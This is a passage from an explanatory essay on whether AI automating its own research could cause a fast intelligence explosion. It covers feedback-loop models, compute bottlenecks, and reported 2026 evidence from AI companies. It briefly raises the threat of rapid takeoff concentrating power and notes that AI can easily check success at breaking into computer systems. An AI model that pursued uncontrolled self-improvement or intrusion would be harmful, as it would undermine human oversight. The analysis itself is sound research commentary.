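| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 30 months | 2 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 15 months | about a week | 17 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing power. If better software helps as much as more computing power, each doubling adds about 4.5 points and ten add about 45. GPT-6 Astra scores 41 points higher than GPT-4, and that progress took three and a half years. The row for r = 1 therefore resembles the recent past, though much of the recent progress came from bigger computers. At r = 1.2 the same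 progress would take two and a half years, and at r = 3 a little over one.

### When acceleration would look like a jump

Every row of the table describes a smooth curve. At r = 1.2, the acceleration would be hard to notice at first, since each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the last. At r = 3, people inside the company would see progress speed up month by month, but outsiders might see a much more abrupt change. Seven of the ten doublings would happen in the last six months. If the company released one model at the start of those six months and another at the end, the public would see a gain of about 30 points, or more than two years of progress at the recent rate.

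A competitor could also fall behind quickly. If it follows the same path three months later, it starts less than one doubling behind. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, the competitor is about five behind if r = 3, but only between one and two if r = 1.2. So the loop could support Yudkowsky's claim about concentration as well as his claim about speed, but only if r is well above 1.

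The forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests on her blog Planned Obsolescence comparing takeoffs by the progress of physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then invents in weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop starts only when machines also make the chips and the factories, so the physical world changes earlier. Even then, a world of automated science becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's own abilities would rise smoothly on the fast view too.

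### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI can't build on its successor before the successor exists. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. He compares it to the delay when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps, about one every tenth of a second. For AI, a step might take seconds if the system rewrites its own prompts, months if it redesigns how it trains the next model, and decades if it needs a new way of making chips.

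Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Larger improvements per generation aren't enough, because a finite number of finite improvements gives a finite result. Christiano's 24-month series, for example, depends on its generations getting ever shorter. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could keep shortening them indefinitely. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, then settle into a much faster steady rate, and finally level off as software approached its limits.

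A minimum generation time keeps the model from reaching infinity but may not make the process much safer. Suppose again that r = 3, and that each doubling requires a new generation, which takes at least a month. The first six doublings are unaffected, because even the shortest of them, the sixth, takes almost exactly a month. The next four take a month each, so all ten are complete after about 17 months instead of 15. Ord makes a similar point about a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and nothing accelerates further. People would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

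### Davidson's forecast

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much larger model in 2023, which Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten. Davidson ranks AIs by the computing needed to train them, adjusted for better software. He estimates that an AI that could do every human job would take between ten and a billion times as much computing to train as one that could do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. He considers values around ten thousand most likely. In the model, investors put in more money once AI looks impressive, and AI gradually takes over the work of improving software and chips.

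One calculation from this research shows why the last stage could be so quick. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. If ideas are a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI arrives, a doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. By the same calculation, a tenth of the computers that trained the first AGI could run 100 million copies of it. Together, the copies would complete a doubling in about two weeks, which the calculation rounds up to a month.

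Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to 100 per cent in about three years, and then become vastly superhuman within 1 to 12 months. That last step is short enough to count as a fast takeoff. But it would follow three years in which AI became able to do most of the economy's work, so people would have a good deal of warning. Davidson therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about how quickly human-level AI might become superintelligent, and with Christiano about what would happen beforehand.

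The model has more than sixty parameters, many of them guesses. Alexander found that changing most of them moved the dates without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappeared when he assumed that extra researchers mostly get in one another's way, or that a few tasks hold up everything else. It also disappeared under the model's "conservative" settings, even after he restored those two assumptions to their usual values, and he couldn't tell why.

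A more basic limitation is that, in Davidson's model, AI ability rises smoothly with adjusted computing. MIRI worries that somebody will find a new kind of AI that works far better than deep learning, which would make forecasts based on computing irrelevant. Alexander reports that Davidson acknowledges he mostly assumed this possibility away. The model can therefore show that a very fast takeoff doesn't need a new kind of AI, without ruling out that somebody will find one.

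### Whether r exceeds 1

In the simple model, r is the most important number to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges also extended below it. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

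Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher method and also estimate r at about 1. In the data they use, software efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips each roughly tripled every year. If effort and efficiency grow equally fast, r is 1. An estimate this close to the threshold is nearly useless for predicting a jump, because r = 0.75 and r = 1.2 have opposite consequences and the data aren't precise enough to distinguish them.

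S also measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that even unlimited computing might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that no program can score. But AI systems that do research could try to make their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient. The simple model leaves that out, so he thinks of it as something like a lower bound on what could happen.

### Do AI researchers need more chips?

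Researchers need not only ideas but also computers to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training. A company can copy its AI researchers in minutes but can't add chips that quickly. If the copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments, a hundred million of them may achieve little more than a few thousand.

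How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson represents this with a number called ρ and sets it at −0.5, based on comparable cases in economics. If labour and computing count equally, research output is then

(0.5 × labour^(−0.5) + 0.5 × computing^(−0.5))^(−2).

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. A hundred times as much labour raises output only to 3.3, and unlimited labour can't raise it above 4. If ρ were 0, a hundred times as much labour would raise output to 10, and output would have no ceiling. Small differences in ρ therefore matter a lot when labour becomes almost free.

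Daniel Eth and Davidson answered this objection in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, which they also posted on LessWrong. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. The same chips can then run more of them, so the ceiling in the formula rises as software improves. This is a good reply if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers can learn only from experiments nearly as large as the best models, and those models keep growing, the savings will go into larger experiments instead of more of them.

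In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing to see what each team achieves. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

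Training could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that recent algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only on computers larger than those available, and progress would stall until someone built bigger ones. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers only because their employers kept buying larger computers. If companies couldn't get more chips, their researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work better on the chips they already had.

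### Growth that starts and then stalls

AI might also be good at only part of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, compares parts of AI development by how easily AI agents can improve them. Agents can try thousands of prompts cheaply and keep what works. They will probably find it harder to improve the first and largest stage of training, because finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money.

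Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing that process needs to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would accelerate for a while, perhaps impressively, and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely. They also describe a feedback loop in which AI gets better quickly at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, but much more slowly at messier work. Such an AI could transform AI research while much of the economy stayed the same, although it might also discover a way of learning that helped with everything else.

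These possibilities weaken the case for a single explosion that carries AI to superintelligence. Some danger would remain, because an AI can also easily check whether it has succeeded in breaking into a computer system.

### Evidence from 2026

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion. In a short account of the Cunningham paper, METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for research without humans or for growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, instead ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or chips from outside the feedback loop.

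Cunningham and colleagues' test multiplies r by two other quantities: how much more research gets done when AI improves, and how much AI improves when software becomes more efficient. The simple model assumes that these two cancel out, so that labour rises in proportion to software. Cunningham and colleagues instead assume that r = 1 and that AI gains 6.5 points on Epoch's index for each unit of growth in the logarithm of software efficiency. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, Anthropic's research would have had to become about 15 per cent more productive when it changed models.

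The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. In a later Anthropic survey, the company's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably much too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

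This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent rate would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Another estimate in the paper has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. If research effort had grown tenfold and efficiency threefold, the threshold would be about 32 per cent. METR calls the calculation very loose and a first draft, and says a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

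The companies' own figures show AI doing much more of the work:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but says of systems that design their own successors, "We are not there yet."
- Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models.
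- In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.
- OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

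All of these figures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to advertise what their products can do, and none of them measures r. If AI did 26 per cent of the necessary work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A steady rise in AI's share of the work could therefore have little effect on the pace for a long time and then a very large one. Companies can soften this effect by moving people to work that AI can't do, but the pace while people still do most of the work is little guide to the pace afterwards.

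METR found that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. This measures the pace of progress directly, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loop, in which AI helps build better AI, from everything else that changed. Leading companies have also been hiring quickly and buying more chips, and progress that accelerates only for those reasons will slow down when they stop. Naam, who is more sceptical, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September. Flat results would fit the idea that the loop mainly improves work that AI can easily check.

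A September paper by more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, takes the possibility of acceleration more seriously. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that in some tentative extrapolations, AI automates research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Extrapolating the length of projects AI can handle does not show how much each project would improve the next AI.

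Ord doubts that such measurements can settle the question in advance. Whether growth explodes depends on the whole future course of the loop, and returns that look weak now could strengthen later, or strong ones could weaken. He still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, and he thinks governments might require companies to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software is improving inside the companies, what they spend on each part of their research, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. The companies have published some of this for particular models, but not enough for outsiders to tell whether the loop is close to sustaining itself.
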